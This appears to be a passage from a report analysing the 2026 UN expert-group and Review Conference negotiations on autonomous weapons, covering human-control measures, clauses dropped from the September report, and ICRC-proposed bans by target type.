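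A rule can set a minimum without containing numbers. A law that requires every car to have brakes, without giving a stopping distance, excludes cars with no brakes but not cars with bad ones. Variant B sets roughly this kind of minimum.

The two views also imply different rules for combining the measures. If the measures are not cumulative, an army can leave out the off switch and make up for it with a small search area. On the Red Cross's view, an army cannot make up for leaving a measure out entirely, though a very small search area could still make up for a slow off switch. The Red Cross's rule resembles a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero but otherwise lets a high score offset a low one.

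Bangladesh objected to expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" because it feared that safeguards were becoming optional. It also warned that indirect control must not become merely remote or procedural. Nigeria was similarly worried about nominal human involvement and wanted control to be sufficient for informed judgement, which would have restored part of the idea in the July 2024 clause.

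The chair's solution was an introductory sentence that Norway praised for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan was willing to accept it, reasoning that if states couldn't make the list mandatory, they should at least not make it optional. Such a sentence helps diplomats finish a report, but it would be much less useful to a court deciding whether an army that ignored one of the measures had broken the rule.

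The limit on the number of engagements was the measure closest to an exact threshold. After the chair removed it, Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed the removal. Its supporters had a good case, because if a munition needs new authorisation after each strike, a single decision can't lead to a series of attacks during a long search. Article 36 feared this outcome when it insisted on control over individual attacks. A general limit on the "scale" of an operation leaves much more room for argument.

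China, by contrast, wanted to keep the reference to types of targets but found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive, because armies can comply with the law in different ways on different battlefields.

### What the September report left out

The paragraph numbers changed during the last week as clauses were removed. One of these clauses opposed manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL. According to another automatic United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Removing the clause avoided both problems, though Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The paragraphs on control, previously numbered 35 to 38, became 34 to 37.

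The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, the following day. Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the chair's draft of June 2026 and found that it had also lost:

- the prohibition on using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit
- the limit on the number of engagements
- the rule that a human must carry out or approve any substantial change to the targets or mission parameters during an operation
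- the duty to review modifications that affect how an existing weapon identifies, selects and engages targets
- the requirement that a weapon's operation be sufficiently predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

It is unclear what happened to the rule on mission parameters. Türkiye still referred to a subparagraph on them a few hours before adoption, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. States may have removed it just before adoption, or the report may contain a weaker version.

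The first prohibition is the most serious loss for human control because it required both knowledge and power. The United States called it redundant because another clause already required compliance with international law. Israel held that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm, but doesn't require that people be able to anticipate a weapon's effects for its use to be lawful. If Israel is right, the prohibition went beyond existing law and so wasn't redundant. Austria replied that the prohibition had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing obligations.

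The dispute about predictability was partly about whether "predictable" sets an absolute standard, like "full", or a cut-off that depends on context, like "tall". Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for predictable systems. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation suggested "adequately predictable", meaning predictable enough to inform human judgement. This would have met Türkiye's objection but introduced another undefined cut-off. Russia, India and Israel also complained that terms such as "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear, and a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. The report included none of these terms.

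Before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant direct control. It also understood "must" as reflecting only obligations each state already has.

The Red Cross agreed that control over a weapon's effects is not a new rule, deriving it from existing rules that require users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. Both parties can therefore deny that the wording creates a new standard and still disagree about how much control it requires, because they disagree about what the existing rules require.

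Reactions to the report were mixed. EJIL: Talk! called the consensus on a set of elements a significant diplomatic breakthrough. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it didn't reflect all the progress the group had made. Morales (2026) wrote in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* that the United Nations had defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them. These judgements are compatible, because the group settled a description of the weapons and kept some wording about control but gave up the clauses that would have been easiest to enforce.

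### Bans by type of target

In its working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) also recommends two rules that don't depend on measuring control. One would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly," and the other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as warships and military radars.

The reason for the second rule is that such objects, unlike a school that soldiers occupy for a day, rarely change their status.

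An inspector could apply these rules largely by looking at a weapon's target profile, without asking how long the operator had or what they understood. The drone swarm near Bakhmut would be unlawful if it selected soldiers as targets, however carefully its users had chosen the field. The drone sent to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station would also be unlawful, because propane tanks can be military objectives only through their use or location.

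Variant B would pass both tests if it attacked only military radars, even if a radar stood next to a block of flats. This is the main weakness of the rules as a replacement for human control. The rules can also be too strict. An operator who had watched an enemy headquarters in an ordinary office building for a week and knew it contained no civilians still couldn't use an autonomous weapon against it. The Red Cross therefore wants these bans as the first layer, with the control measures applying to whatever remains lawful.

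A weapon that targets moving vehicles is a borderline case, because it doesn't recognise people but kills whoever is inside. It would probably fail the second rule, because most vehicles aren't military by nature. A weapon that recognises only tanks would pass, although it kills the crew, so the first rule must concern what the weapon selects and not who dies. The argument from human decision needed the same restriction.

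People who hold either the threshold view or the degree view can support the first ban without saying how much control is enough. Those who hold the threshold view can support it because they think no machine should select a human being to kill, and those who hold the degree view because mistakes about people are common and the harm is severe. This may explain some of the ban's appeal after years of argument about wording. On 3 December 2026, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems.

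### The November Review Conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, had to decide what to do with the September report. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve "meaningful human control", a phrase that the experts' drafts had replaced with their own wording.

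Most states wanted a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian's account, reports that more than 100 states had been pressing for new law. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish a treaty within a year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a protocol was weakened. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states haven't agreed on. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia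 reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three both were gone.

Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the parties were left with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" because they couldn't agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding text. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞), in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the experts will continue drafting until 2028, and the conference left them to recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

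The experts can still write prohibitions without the missing words, because an instrument can contain prohibitions that its mandate doesn't mention. But a state that opposes a particular prohibition can now argue that nobody agreed to write any. It can also block the prohibition, since the experts work by consensus. Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules for these weapons will have to pursue them outside the convention.

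Whether the instrument will be legally binding is still undecided, and this may also affect its wording. States often accept clearer language in a document that doesn't bind them, so the experts could agree more easily on a limit for search times or engagements if the instrument is voluntary. Exceeding that limit would then break a political commitment without being illegal.
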